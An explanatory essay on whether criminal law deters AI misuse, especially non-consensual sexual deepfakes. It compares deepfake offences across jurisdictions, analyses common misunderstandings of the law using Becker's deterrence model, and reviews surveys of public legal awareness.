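# Can criminal law deter AI misuse when potential offenders misunderstand the law?

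## The new offences and the ways people misread them

A sexual deepfake is a fake sexual or nude image of a real person, made with AI without that person's consent. A few years ago, making a convincing one took time and some skill. Now anyone can upload an ordinary photograph to a nudify tool (an app, a website or a chatbot feature) and get a fake nude. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that nudify websites draw more than 40 million unique visitors a month. (NCII is non-consensual intimate imagery, and CSAM is child sexual abuse material.) The paper also cites a study of the message board 4chan in which 55.8% of the targets were not celebrities, up from 4.7% in earlier research, which suggests that users increasingly pick people from their own lives.

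Governments have responded with new criminal offences. One purpose is general deterrence, in which people refrain from a crime because they expect punishment, without having been punished themselves. Alex Davies-Jones, a British justice minister, announced the start date of one of the new offences in *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images* (2026) and called it "a clear and unequivocal message". Whether such a message reaches the people likely to offend depends on three things that are easily confused. Certainty is how likely punishment is. Severity is how harsh the punishment would be. Legal awareness is knowing that an act is a crime, as distinct from knowing the penalty or the chance of being caught.

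### What the offences cover

The main federal law in the United States is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which took effect as criminal law on 19 May 2025. It makes it a crime to use an online service to "knowingly publish" an intimate image of an identifiable person, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery", the Act's term for a fake made or altered with AI or similar means. If the fake shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the person did not consent to publication, had not voluntarily exposed what the image depicts in a public or commercial setting, and suffered harm or was meant to suffer it, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. If it shows someone under 18, the publisher must instead intend to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire, according to a summary in the National Law Review. Certain threats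 to publish are also crimes.

The Act does not make it a crime to create or keep a sexual deepfake. Since 19 May 2026, it has required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, a duty enforced by the Federal Trade Commission. Some states go further. Texas punishes producing a sexual deepfake as well as distributing it, and Florida punishes generating or soliciting one.

In England and Wales, the Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to share intimate images, including fakes, without consent, or to threaten to share them. Section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then made it an offence to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of another adult who does not consent, unless the creator reasonably believes that the adult does. This applies even if the creator never shares the image, and the prosecution need not show malice, sexual purpose or harm.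 Asking for such an image is a separate offence. A person can commit it by accepting an offer, posting a general request or asking someone abroad, whether or not anyone ever produces the image. Creating and asking each carry at most six months in prison, a fine, or both.

South Korea has gone furthest among the countries that Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, compared for members of the Northern Ireland Assembly. Creating a sexual deepfake there carries up to seven years in prison, and possessing, buying, saving or watching one carries up to three. Australia's 2024 federal law punishes transmitting such material with up to six years, or seven if the sender also created or altered it. Australian states decide whether to criminalise making a fake without sending it, and several have since done so. The table gives the maximum terms from Bailie's comparison, for images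 of adults only.

| Jurisdiction | Acts covered | Maximum prison term | Is it a crime to make one and keep it private? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US (federal) | Publishing; threatening to publish | 2 years | No |
| Florida | Generating or soliciting; possessing with intent to promote maliciously | 5 years | Yes |
| England and Wales | Creating or requesting (separate offences cover sharing and threats) | 6 months | Yes |
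| South Korea | Creating; possessing, buying, saving or watching | 7 years; 3 years | Yes |
| Australia (federal) | Transmitting; transmitting after creating or altering | 6 years; 7 years | No |
| Victoria | Producing, distributing or threatening to distribute | 3 years | Yes |
| New South Wales | Altering or creating; threats | 3 years | Yes |
| South Australia | Creating or distributing; threatening to distribute | 2 years; 1 year | Yes |
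| Canada | Distributing; some threats to distribute | 10 years | No |
| Netherlands | Producing or possessing; distributing | 1 year; 2 years | Yes |

Sexual images of children come under older and harsher law. In England and Wales it was already illegal to make, possess or share sexual images of under-18s, including AI-generated ones, and the law firm Lawtons, in *What is the Law on Explicit Deepfakes in the UK?*, puts the maximum sentence at ten years. But the Home Office's factsheet on child sexual abuse material (2026) explained that offenders were training off-the-shelf AI models on abuse imagery and selling the results, and that the models themselves were legal. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a model tuned to produce child abuse images, with a maximum of five years. In late August 2026 the government's legislation database still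 marked this offence "prospective", meaning not yet in force, although the same Act's ban on making or supplying nudify tools, including those that fake nudes of adults, had applied since 29 June. That ban carries a maximum of three years, and the Home Office published police guidance on it on 15 October.

AI-assisted fraud has not needed a comparable set of offences, because fraud law mostly applies whatever tool the offender uses. England's Fraud Act 2006 punishes dishonest false representations with up to ten years in prison, and these can include telephone calls made with a cloned voice. Someone who uses a cloned voice to empty a pensioner's bank account can hardly think it legal. If any of the evidence on sexual images applies to fraud, it is probably the evidence about the penalty and the chance of being caught. The law on election deepfakes seems more like the law on sexual deepfakes,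 since its rules are recent and patchy. South Korea has banned deepfake campaign videos in the 90 days before an election since January 2024. American states have passed a variety of restrictions, and in 2025 a federal judge struck down California's on free-speech grounds.

### Five misunderstandings

People can be wrong about these offences in five ways. They may not know that the act is a crime, think that only sharing is covered, think that a fake image does not count, misjudge the penalty, or misjudge the chance of being caught. Surveys and interviews have begun to measure how common some of these errors are. The statutes themselves partly explain why people make them.

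Plain unawareness is the easiest to understand, because the law is new and its start dates are confusing. The Data (Use and Access) Act received Royal Assent, the formal step that turns a bill into law, on 19 June 2025, but separate regulations brought its creation offence into force only on 6 February 2026. For more than seven months, anyone who had read that Parliament had outlawed creating sexual deepfakes would have been wrong to think that police could already charge people with the new offence. The 2026 Act also takes effect in stages. Datalaw, a training company, sells lawyers a session on which of the Act's offences are in force, describing the confusion as "the practical problem this session solves", so it seems unrealistic to expect a seventeen-year-old to know.

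Differences in the law across the UK add to the confusion. Creating a sexual deepfake of an adult is a crime in England, but when Bailie wrote in August 2026, Scotland and Northern Ireland had consulted on an equivalent offence without enacting one. The tools also give users little indication that they may be breaking the law. Mai and colleagues describe a test in which researchers asked 155 face-swap services to put a face onto a nude image, and 70% complied. A user who gets no refusal or warning could reasonably assume that nothing is wrong.

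The belief that the law covers only sharing probably survives because it is true in some places. It is correct under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, Australia's federal law and the Canadian offence, but wrong in England, South Korea and Texas. English-language news about deepfake law crosses borders freely, so someone in Manchester can read an accurate account of the American rule and wrongly apply it at home. The belief also fits a common intuition that an image nobody else sees hurts no one. Legislators in several countries have decided otherwise. Davies-Jones explained when announcing the English offence that the creation of the images and the fear that someone may share them can both cause lasting harm.

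Some people make the opposite mistake about scope and think the law is stricter than it is. AGORA, a database of AI laws, summarises the TAKE IT DOWN Act as prohibiting the use of AI "to create or distribute" such forgeries. The Act covers only distribution, and the database marks the summary as awaiting review. An American who believed the summary would wrongly think that creating a forgery privately is a federal crime, and might hold back for that reason. Correcting people's understanding of the law will therefore not always make them more cautious.

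The idea that a fake does not count rests on an intuition that no real body was exposed and no camera was present. In England and Wales, however, fakeness is an element of the offence, because a "purported intimate image" is defined as something that appears to be a photograph or film of the person but is not one, or not only one. The intuition has some basis in American legal history. In 2002, in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the Supreme Court held that purely synthetic sexual imagery of children is protected speech unless it is obscene or depicts an actual, identifiable child. Someone who half-remembers that ruling may conclude that computer-made images are legal, but the exception for identifiable children covers an image that a nudify tool makes from a photograph of a classmate.

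The English creation offence covers only images that look like a photograph or film, so an obvious cartoon of an adult falls outside it. But a separate English offence of possessing "prohibited images" of children extends to cartoons, illustrations and animations, so anyone who assumes that a drawing of a child is also safer than a photograph may be misreading the law.

Section 138 also contains an exception that could mislead somebody who has heard of it second-hand. Modifying a real photograph is not "creating" an intimate image if the result shows the same person and reveals nothing intimate that the original did not. Retouching the lighting on an existing nude is therefore outside the creation offence, though sharing it without consent may still be a crime. Undressing somebody who was clothed in the original is within the offence. Friends could easily shorten the exception to "editing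 a photo is allowed", which would be wrong about undressing, the most important case.

Penalties are hard to guess because they vary so much between countries and between victims. Making a fake nude of an adult and showing it to no one carries up to six months in England and up to seven years in South Korea, and is not a federal crime in the United States. Within England, a larger difference depends on how old the person pictured appears to be. The six-month maximum applies only if they appear to be 18 or over. If they appear to be a child, the law on indecent images applies instead, with a maximum of ten years and a place on the sex offenders' register. A sixth-former who uses an app to make fake nudes of two classmates, one aged 18 and the other 16, could face maximum sentences that differ by a factor of twenty, though courts sentence young defendants far below the maximum, so this ratio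 is a poor guide to the sentence either image would actually bring. Few people are likely to know where the age line falls or how much it changes the penalty.

Unlike the other four, the chance of being caught has no official figure that a person could look up. Deterrence depends on perceived certainty, a person's own estimate of that chance, which may be far from the real one. Nobody can measure the real chance well either. In a parliamentary answer of January 2026, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, a Home Office minister pointed to published police figures for threats to share intimate images, but these do not separate fakes from genuine photographs. The National Police Chiefs' Council, in *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes*, describes the abuse as vastly under-reported, and the domestic-abuse charity Refuge finds rising reports of intimate image abuse alongside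 low charge rates. A would-be offender who assumes they won't be caught may be roughly right, in which case the problem is enforcement and legal education will not fix it.

One provision does raise the actual odds of conviction, though probably few people have heard of it. Magistrates' courts in England can ordinarily try minor offences only if proceedings begin within six months. For creating or requesting a deepfake, prosecutors have up to three years from the offence, provided they charge within six months of having enough evidence. An image found on a laptop two years after it was made can therefore still lead to a conviction.

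### Where the law itself is unclear

Not all uncertainty about these offences comes from public misunderstanding. Mai and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, searched the law of England and Wales and the United States for terms whose application depends on a technical judgement that nobody can yet make reliably, and found many. Several affect what an ordinary person could know in advance.

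An adult deepfake is criminal only if it depicts a real person, but existing guidance does not specify how close the likeness must be, or which features count, for that person to be identifiable. A face swap leaves little doubt because it contains the victim's face. An image generated from a text description is harder to judge because it may resemble someone only in part. Researchers who examined six systems trained on synthetic faces could match those faces to real people in the training data, but human reviewers disagreed about whether some of the pairs looked alike. Tattoos, skin marks and hands can identify people in real photographs, but it is unclear whether anyone has tested them on AI-generated images.

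People can also misread the difference between what a tool can do and what it is for. Many general image editors can produce nudes, and lawmakers have avoided banning them all by basing the offences on purpose. The English test for nudify tools is whether a reasonable person would consider that the maker made the tool for that use, with a defence for makers who took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual images. The test in Texas's 2025 AI law is the developer's sole intent, while Tennessee's is what the tool was designed for. Minnesota's law is based on the service's function instead, and exempts services that require substantial individual skill from the user. Mai and colleagues knew of no prosecutions in either country that would show how courts apply the intent tests. They expect future cases to depend on circumstantial evidence, such as how a seller advertised a model or the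 filenames on a seized computer. Capability can also be hard to establish, since an offender may combine a general editing model with a small add-on file trained on one person's face, and neither part alone is a generator of sexual images.

Both countries treat data that someone can convert into an illegal image as equivalent to the image, so storing an image in a zip file does not avoid the law. Possessing an AI model might therefore be an offence if a user could extract a specific illegal training image from its weights. The research mostly suggests otherwise. One study tried to recover 350,000 of the most heavily duplicated training images from a model and found only 109 near-copies. But the question remains open for the small add-on files that offenders favour, which helps explain why British ministers wanted a specific offence for child-abuse image generators instead of relying on the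 image laws.

The American statute does not define "publish", and neither does the law it amends, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*. Posting a fake to a public forum plainly counts as publishing, but a teenager could not tell from the text whether sending it to one friend does.

These open questions don't arise in the typical case, such as uploading a named colleague's holiday photograph to a nudify site, where there is no doubt about identity or intent. They matter mainly to people who build or distribute tools. A clearer public information campaign for that group would be difficult to write, because some of their questions have not been decided by any court.

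### Why ignorance is no defence, and why that does not help

Courts in England and the United States generally hold that not knowing the law is no defence, and the new offences follow that rule. A defendant charged with creating a deepfake in England can escape conviction if they reasonably believed that the person depicted consented, and the court will consider what steps they took to find out. Someone charged with possessing a child-abuse image generator can plead that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Both provisions cover mistakes about facts, and neither statute has a defence for someone who knew what the image or program was but thought it legal. The word "knowingly" in the American Act probably does not change this, because the Supreme Court held in *Bryan v. United States* (1998) that the term ordinarily requires knowledge of the facts and not of the law. The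 rule has exceptions elsewhere, such as in South Korea, whose Criminal Act excuses a person who had reasonable grounds for believing the act lawful.

The traditional case for the rule is partly about incentives. Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge, argued in *The Common Law* (1881) that accepting ignorance as an excuse would reward people for staying ignorant. This is a reasonable argument about people who suspect there may be a law to find. A driver in a foreign country knows there is a speed limit, and the rule gives that driver a reason to check it. But someone who thinks of a nudify app as a crude joke never wonders whether using it is illegal, so the rule gives them no reason to look up the law and affects them only in court, after the image exists.

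It keeps convictions possible, which has some value for deterrence if other people hear about them, but it leaves someone else to tell people what the law is. The published law isn't much use to a beginner either. The English creation offence is in section 66E of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, but section 66D explains what counts as an "intimate state" and section 66G explains what counts as a reasonable belief in consent. A reader would then need a separate set of regulations to find out whether any of it was in force.

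## How a criminal law is meant to change a decision

Someone who has never read the Sexual Offences Act still decides whether to upload a colleague's photograph to a nudify site. Economists usually describe such decisions using a model from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published 1968). Becker argued that offenders have much the same basic motives as other people, and offend because their benefits and costs differ. In this model, a person offends when they expect to gain more from the offence than from any other use of the same time and resources.

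In this model, the value of an offence to the offender is

pU(Y − S) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where Y is the gain, p is the chance of punishment, S is what the punishment would cost the offender in the same units as the gain, and U is how much the offender values each outcome. The expression becomes simpler for a person who is indifferent to risk, meaning someone for whom a 5% chance of losing 3,000 is exactly as bad as losing 150 for certain. The value is then Y − pS, so the person offends if the gain exceeds p × S.

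For AI misuse it helps to add two terms, one for doubt about whether the act is a crime at all and one for the effort it takes. A person who is indifferent to risk then offends if

gain > q × p × S + f

Here q is how likely the person thinks it is, from 0 to 1, that the act is a crime. If it is a crime, p is how likely they think punishment is, and S is how severe they think that punishment would be. The effort the act takes is f, which includes platform friction, the steps a service takes to make misuse slower or harder. Because q, p and S are beliefs, they may not match the law or police figures.

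In their survey *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) also say that predicting behaviour requires knowing how people perceive p and S. They give less attention to mistakes about the rule itself. In a footnote, they consider people who do not know whether liability depends on fault, and judge that mistake less likely to matter. Leaving out q matters little in a theory of burglary, because burglars know that burglary is illegal, but it matters much more for an offence that is only months old.

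### A worked example

Suppose someone would gain 100 from making a fake nude on a site that takes no effort to use. The figures here are invented, so only their relative sizes matter. The person thinks there is a 30% chance that making the image is a crime and, if it is, a 5% chance of a punishment as bad as losing 3,000. The expected loss is 0.3 × 0.05 × 3,000 = 45, which is less than 100, so the person goes ahead.

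| What changes | q | p | S | f | Expected cost | Does the person offend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.05 | 3,000 | 0 | 45 | Yes |
| Parliament doubles the penalty and the person never hears | 0.3 | 0.05 | 3,000 | 0 | 45 | Yes |
| The person believes the penalty has doubled | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6,000 | 0 | 90 | Yes |
| The person learns that the act is a crime | 1 | 0.05 | 3,000 | 0 | 150 | No |
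| Visible enforcement raises the believed chance of punishment | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3,000 | 0 | 180 | No |
| The service adds friction | 0.3 | 0.05 | 3,000 | 60 | 105 | No |

Doubling the statutory penalty has no effect on a person who never hears of it. Someone who only revises S upwards still offends, because the cost exceeds the gain only if S passes about 6,700. In practice, anyone who hears that the penalty for making sexual deepfakes has doubled also learns that making them is a crime. The cost then reaches 300. Learning that the act is criminal has the larger effect, multiplying the cost by more than three, while the longer sentence only doubles it.

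Because q, p and S are multiplied together, a low value for any one reduces the effect of the other two. Someone who is sure that the act is legal expects no punishment, however long the sentence is and however active the police are. Friction is added to the expected punishment rather than multiplied by it, so it affects a lawyer and someone who has never thought about the law equally. But if q is zero, friction alone has to outweigh the gain, and 60 would not be enough.

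The assumption that offenders are indifferent to risk also implies that doubling p and doubling S are equally effective, since either raises the cost from 45 to 90. That looks wrong. In the review *Perceptual Deterrence*, the social psychologist Tyler (2024) concludes that the perceived likelihood of punishment matters most, its speed next and its severity least. Becker knew that experienced judges held a similar view, and showed that within this framework it implies that offenders like risk. Another possible explanation is that people may not notice when a legislature changes the severity of a punishment, but tend to notice when the police arrest someone they know.

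Becker's model also shows why governments might rely on severe punishment anyway. Police and courts are expensive, so if offenders were indifferent to risk, a state could save money by catching very few of them and punishing those few very harshly, without changing the number of offences. This works only if would-be offenders know how harsh the punishment is, which is doubtful for a new offence.

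Beliefs about p can also change slowly. Polinsky and Shavell imagine the authorities raising the chance of punishment from 10% to 15% when people take at least a year to realise it has changed, so the extra spending deters little for some time. Buechel, Feess and Muehlheusser (2020) model "naive" offenders, whose beliefs do not follow the real risk, and find that enforcement is less valuable when there are more such offenders, unless the authorities also try to influence their beliefs. Tyler cites an estimate that a risk below about 30% has little or no effect on behaviour. If that is right, the table overstates the effect of enforcement, because a rise from 5% to 20% would leave the risk below 30% and the person still offending.

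### When accurate information weakens deterrence

Another person would also gain 100 and also thinks there is a 30% chance that the act is a crime, but believes that the police trace half of all offenders. The expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.5 × 3,000 = 450, so this person does not offend. Then they learn from an accurate article about deepfake law that the act is certainly a crime and that only about 2% of offenders face punishment. The expected penalty falls to 1 × 0.02 × 3,000 = 60, so they go ahead.

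If the person had learned only the law, the cost would have risen to 1,500, and if they had learned only the odds, it would have fallen to 18.

Tyler describes research on a publicised crackdown on drunk driving, which reduced offending at first. Over time, drivers realised that the real risk was still low, and offending returned to its earlier level. Tyler argues that deterrence relies heavily on people overestimating the risk. Polinsky and Shavell note that an enforcement agency may decline to publish the odds in the hope that people will overestimate them.

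Charities such as Refuge publicise low charge rates because they want the police to do better, but would-be offenders can read the same figures. An education campaign can explain the offence without mentioning the odds of punishment, but people will still learn those odds by experience if classmates make fakes and nothing happens. The lasting remedy is to raise the real chance of punishment.

### Three hurdles

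In *Does Criminal Law Deter?* (2004), law professor Paul Robinson and psychologist John Darley turned these difficulties into a general argument. They accept that having a system of police, courts and punishment deters crime, but doubt that legislators can achieve much by adjusting its rules and penalties. They argue that a rule changes a person's conduct only if the person knows the rule, directly or indirectly, judges that the disadvantages of breaking it outweigh the benefits, and is able and willing to apply that judgment when acting.

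A rule deters only the would-be offenders who clear all three hurdles. If half of those who reached each hurdle cleared it, the rule would stop only one in eight. The argument applies to new offences too, because adding one changes the rule.

The inequality above covers the hurdles of knowledge and cost, but not whether people think about the consequences when they act. Drink, anger or an audience of friends can keep them from considering consequences they know well. Tyler reports that deterrence works for economically motivated crimes such as residential burglary, but not for crimes that are expressive or arise in the heat of the moment. Sexual deepfakes include both sorts. Someone who takes orders for fakes at a fixed price is running a business, while a boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate because friends in a group chat dared him to is probably not weighing the consequences.

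Robinson and Darley stress that delaying punishment also weakens deterrence. The long time limit for charging people under the English creation offence helps prosecutors convict, but it also allows punishment to come long after the offence. Suppose the person in the worked example knows the law, so the cost is 150, but cares only half as much about a penalty that might come in two years. They then count the cost as 75 and offend.

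Nudify tools have also removed most of the time in which a person making a fake could have had second thoughts. Adding friction restores some of that time, which may matter more than the extra effort it requires. A legal warning shown to someone about to act could both inform them of the rule and bring it to mind while they are deciding.

### Can people guess the law?

One reply to Robinson and Darley is that nobody needs to read a statute to know that murder is a crime. The legal scholar William Stuntz, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2018), argued that criminal codes "do not and cannot speak to ordinary citizens directly". Most people avoid serious wrongs because they know that others think them seriously wrong, and only secondarily because of prison. If so, low legal awareness may do little harm.

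Darley, Robinson and Carlsmith (2001), in *The Ex Ante Function of the Criminal Law*, tested how people form their ideas of the law. They recruited 203 people, mostly university staff, in Wisconsin, Texas, North Dakota and South Dakota, each of which had a criminal rule that most American states lacked. Respondents read four short stories and said what punishment they thought was right, then what punishment they thought their state would impose. Wisconsin, for instance, requires people to help a victim when they can do so safely. In one story, a man leaves an injured woman in the street and does not call for help. In Wisconsin, 36% of respondents expected the state to punish him, compared with 39% elsewhere.

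In three of the four stories, people's estimates of the law followed their own moral opinions, and the actual law made no detectable difference. Only Texans seemed to know their state's unusual rule, which permits deadly force to protect property. So people do have an idea of what the law is, but they form it largely by assuming that it matches their own moral opinions.

Robinson and Kurzban, in *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice*, report that people across demographic groups and cultures share intuitions about physical aggression, taking things without consent and deception in transactions. This supports Stuntz where the state agrees with those intuitions. AI-assisted fraud is deception in a transaction, which helps explain why few people could think it legal. Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2010), in *A Core of Agreement*, dispute how far this agreement goes and argue that judgments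 of criminal wrongdoing vary significantly between cultural groups.

Even if Robinson and Kurzban are right about the core, a sexual deepfake that its maker shows to nobody does not fit easily inside it. The maker touches nobody and deceives nobody, and whether the maker takes anything is disputed. *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (McGlynn and Toparlak, 2024), an opinion by two legal academics arguing for a creation offence, describes the act as stealing a person's identity and likeness. Whether someone guesses that it is a crime probably depends on whether they accept that description or think of the act as private fantasy.

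If people infer the law from their morals, those who see nothing wrong with making a fake will tend to think it legal, and they are also the people most likely to make one. Moral intuition is therefore least reliable as a guide to the law among the people the law most needs to deter. A survey of the general public could find high legal awareness and still reveal little about potential offenders. According to a review on Jotwell, a website where academics review legal scholarship, a survey by the law professor Arden Rowell found that respondents tended to believe the law matched what they wanted it to be. Rowell could not tell whether their wishes shaped their beliefs or the reverse.

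The reviewer suggests that a legal system may work without people knowing its rules, as long as the rules match their intuitions. That seems right for much of the criminal law. But legislators created the offence of making a deepfake partly because many people were doing it and did not regard it as a serious wrong, so they cannot rely on people's intuitions to match the law here.

### Shame without law

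Another reply is that people who know nothing about the law still fear what others would think of them. Informal sanctions, such as shame, lost friends or a lost job, don't depend on q. Suppose the person in the worked example believes there is a 10% chance that friends or colleagues will find out, and that this would cost them 800. That adds 80 to the expected cost of 45, and the total of 125 is enough to stop them. A person who would feel guilty even if nobody found out has a further reason to refrain.

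For sexual deepfakes, though, shame has two weaknesses. First, nobody may ever find out about an image that its maker keeps private. McGlynn and Toparlak observe that the police will get involved only if they somehow learn of the image, perhaps because the maker tells the victim or someone hacks the file, and the same is true of friends and employers. Second, the people who find out may approve. McGlynn and Toparlak describe chat rooms where men share fakes and tips for making them, and there, being found out is part of the reward. The tools' makers encourage this attitude. Those behind ClothOff, a popular nudify app, have defended it by saying that its users "appreciate the humor".

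Shame and law are also more connected than the reply implies. A friend who knows that making the image is a crime has a stronger reason to object, and a school or employer can more easily justify discipline. If the people around a would-be offender know the law, the informal penalties could therefore be greater even if the offender never learns it.

Tyler raises the objection, which some researchers accept, that threatening people with penalties weakens the moral reasons they already had for obeying the rules. In the best-known example, *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late. The danger seems smaller for a criminal offence because a conviction, unlike a late fee, carries blame. It is still a reason for a campaign to explain the harm to the victim as well as the maximum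 sentence.

### How an offence can work indirectly

McGlynn and Toparlak's argument does not depend on would-be offenders weighing their chances of being caught. They concede that a creation offence is hard to enforce, because the offender is difficult to identify and may be in another country. They do cite a survey by the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American campaign group, in which most respondents who admitted image-based abuse said criminal penalties would have been most likely to stop them. But asking about penalties makes people think about them, and according to Robinson and Darley, people often don't think about them at the time of the offence.

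Their main argument is that a criminal offence sets a norm. They argue that people will see making these images as normal and acceptable while it is legal. Once it is a crime, teachers and parents can point to the law when they say it is wrong, and attitudes may shift over time. On this view, the law can change the behaviour of someone who never thinks about prison. This also addresses the worry about criminalising teenagers, since the authorities can respond to young offenders with warnings and education, using the offence as the basis for both.

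Darley and colleagues also tested whether a law changes people's moral views, and mostly found no sign of it. Wisconsin residents were no harsher than others towards the man who left the injured woman. Residents of states that require people to retreat before using deadly force were no harsher towards someone who shot an attacker instead of driving away. Texans were more lenient about shooting a burglar, but the researchers believe this attitude came first and produced the law.

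The study was too small to detect slight effects, and the laws were obscure. The researchers searched newspapers from the states' capitals around the time of enactment and found no coverage of the laws. A law that nobody had heard of could not change anyone's morals. Governments have publicized deepfake offences far more, so the expressive argument may work better for them, but it still depends on publicity. It requires less detailed publicity than deterrence does, since people need only hear that the act is wrong and illegal, without knowing the sentence or the chance of punishment.

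The other indirect route works through companies. Britain's Online Safety Act and the European Union's Digital Services Act both use "illegal content" to define what platforms must act on. McGlynn and Toparlak argue that making it an offence to create sexual deepfakes would remove doubt about their legal status. This would strengthen the case for requiring platforms to remove deepfake tutorials and adverts for nudify apps, search engines to stop ranking deepfake sites highly, and payment firms to stop serving those sites. They point out that the largest deepfake website and a nudify app blocked UK visitors after the British government proposed such an offence in 2024, before Parliament had passed it.

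In terms of the inequality, this route raises f and leaves the user's beliefs alone. Its advantage is that a few companies with legal departments have to understand the offence, instead of millions of users. But a site whose owners are anonymous and abroad may ignore the law, and users can move to it from services that obey. The creation offence also adds less than it might seem, at least in England, where publicly posted fakes were already illegal. It mainly strengthens the case against tools that make images for one person's use, and the ban on supplying nudify tools now addresses those directly.

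### Three kinds of offender

A measure that deters one person may have no effect on another. Some people do not know that the act is a crime. Others know but expect no punishment. Professional offenders know, expect some chance of punishment, and accept that risk as part of their work.

People who do not know the law are the natural audience for legal education. The person in the worked example is one of them, and learning the law was enough to change the decision. If that person had believed p was 2% instead of 5%, full knowledge of the law would have raised the expected cost only to 60, which is too little to change the decision. The person would then have joined those who know the law and expect no punishment. A school assembly on deepfake law could have this effect on some pupils if nobody in the school has ever faced consequences.

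Explaining the law further does not deter people who already know it. Someone who is certain an act is illegal (q = 1) and sees a 1% chance of punishment (p = 1%) faces an expected penalty of 30. Doubling the penalty raises that only to 60, still below the gain of 100. To deter this person, either the believed chance of punishment has to rise above one in thirty, or friction has to make up the remaining 70. Persuading such people that the police are active also requires actual police activity.

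Professional offenders come closest to the calculating person in Becker's model, and ignorance of the law explains almost none of their offending. Suppose a fraudster using cloned voices stands to gain 5,000 from a job, puts the chance of punishment at 5% and considers the punishment as bad as losing 30,000. The expected loss is 1,500, so the job remains worthwhile unless the chance of punishment exceeds one in six. A legal warning would give this person no new information.

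Friction that looks trivial next to a gain of 5,000 can matter more to a professional who works in bulk. If one automated call in a thousand succeeds and brings in 2,000, each call is worth only 2 on average, so a check that takes 3 worth of the caller's time or money on each call makes the operation unprofitable. This is an inference from the model, because most direct evidence about friction and AI misuse concerns sexual images.

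Sellers of nudify tools also count as professionals, even though many of their customers do not know the law. Removing one seller may not reduce the supply for long. Tyler notes that when the police imprison a drug dealer, another dealer usually takes over the trade, and closing a popular nudify site leaves the same kind of opening for other sellers.

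## Surveys of what people know about crime and punishment

Robinson and Darley's first hurdle was that people must know a rule before it can change what they do. Since the 1960s, researchers have surveyed the public to find out how many people know the law on robbery, drink-driving, marijuana and other ordinary crimes. Most of these surveys predate nudify tools, but they are the best evidence on how well people learn a criminal law, how long they remember it, and whether those who expect punishment offend less.

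### Marijuana and jail

In the 1970s about a dozen American states "decriminalised" marijuana, which most people understood to mean that someone the police caught with a small amount would pay a civil penalty and could no longer go to jail. Other states kept the threat of jail, so researchers could check whether residents knew which kind of state they lived in. In *Do Citizens Accurately Perceive Marijuana Sanction Risks?*, MacCoun, Pacula and colleagues (2008) analysed a national household survey from 2001 to 2003 that asked about 135,000 adults for the maximum penalty in their state for a first offence of possessing an ounce or less.

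In 2001, 30.7% of people in the decriminalised states named jail, compared with 33.1% elsewhere. About 6% in each group thought jail was mandatory, although no state had such a rule. Nearly a third in each group said they did not know.

The gap was just as small, at 30.9% against 33.2%, when MacCoun and colleagues sorted the states by what their statutes said about jail and criminal records instead of by the label "decriminalised". The label was unreliable, since five of the twelve states that carried it still treated possession as a crime, and seven others had dropped the criminal charge without getting the label. People's answers also did not depend on how many marijuana arrests the police in their state made.

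Teenagers surveyed a generation earlier had done much better. Johnston, O'Malley and Bachman asked high school seniors to describe their state's law, and MacCoun and colleagues reprint the figures. The table shows the share who thought possession could bring a jail sentence and the share who said they did not know.

| Pupils' state | Expected jail, 1976 | Expected jail, 1980 | Did not know, 1976 | Did not know, 1980 |
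|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decriminalised by April 1976 | 14% | 16% | 21% | 32% |
| Decriminalised between then and July 1977 | 58% | 18% | 22% | 22% |
| Did not decriminalise | 39% | 35% | 28% | 30% |

In the states that changed their law between the two surveys, the share of pupils expecting jail fell by 40 percentage points. The samples in those states were small (135 pupils in 1976 and 91 in 1980), but a fall that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and beliefs hardly changed in the states that kept their old law. A change in a criminal statute can therefore change what seventeen-year-olds believe about the penalty within a few years.

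By 2001 the difference had almost disappeared. The comparison is loose, because one survey covered school-leavers and the other covered adults of all ages, and their questions were worded differently. But there is a hint in the school surveys that knowledge faded. In the states that reformed first, the share of pupils who likened possession to a traffic ticket fell from 33% to 21% in four years, and more of them said they did not know. MacCoun and colleagues suggest that people noticed the public argument around the reforms more than the laws themselves, and forgot as the argument died down. In the 1970s all 22 opinion essays on drug legalisation in the *New York Times* mentioned marijuana, but in the 1990s only 15 of 37 did.

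If awareness of deepfake offences follows the same course, surveys taken soon after a law takes effect will probably measure awareness near its peak. A child who enters secondary school in 2030 will not remember the news coverage of 2026, so schools would have to teach the rule to each new year group.

MacCoun and colleagues point out a puzzle in the marijuana figures. Most studies from the years when people knew about the reforms found that use did not rise. Some later studies, from years when residents could barely tell the two kinds of state apart, found more use where the law was softer. If laws change behaviour by changing beliefs, the effect should have appeared in the earlier years instead. Either some of those studies are wrong, or the softer laws affected use in some way that had little to do with what people believed about jail.

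### Who knows more

Marijuana users knew the law somewhat better than other people. Living in a decriminalised state raised the odds of naming a fine or probation instead of jail by about 29% among adults in general, and by about 72% among those who had used marijuana in the past year. This is somewhat encouraging for lawmakers, because deterrence depends more on what potential offenders know about the law than on what everyone else knows.

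*Sometimes Ignorance is Bliss* (Piquero, Piquero and colleagues, 2011) describes Californian research from 1968 in which only 8% of the public knew the penalty for first-degree robbery and 16% knew the penalty for rape with injury. Adult prisoners knew most of the penalties for serious crimes, but inmates of youth institutions knew no more than the public, and pupils in neighbourhoods with a lot of delinquency knew as little as pupils elsewhere. The adult prisoners may well have learned the law from their own trials, which is too late for general deterrence. The findings on young people are more relevant to a sixth-former with a nudify app.

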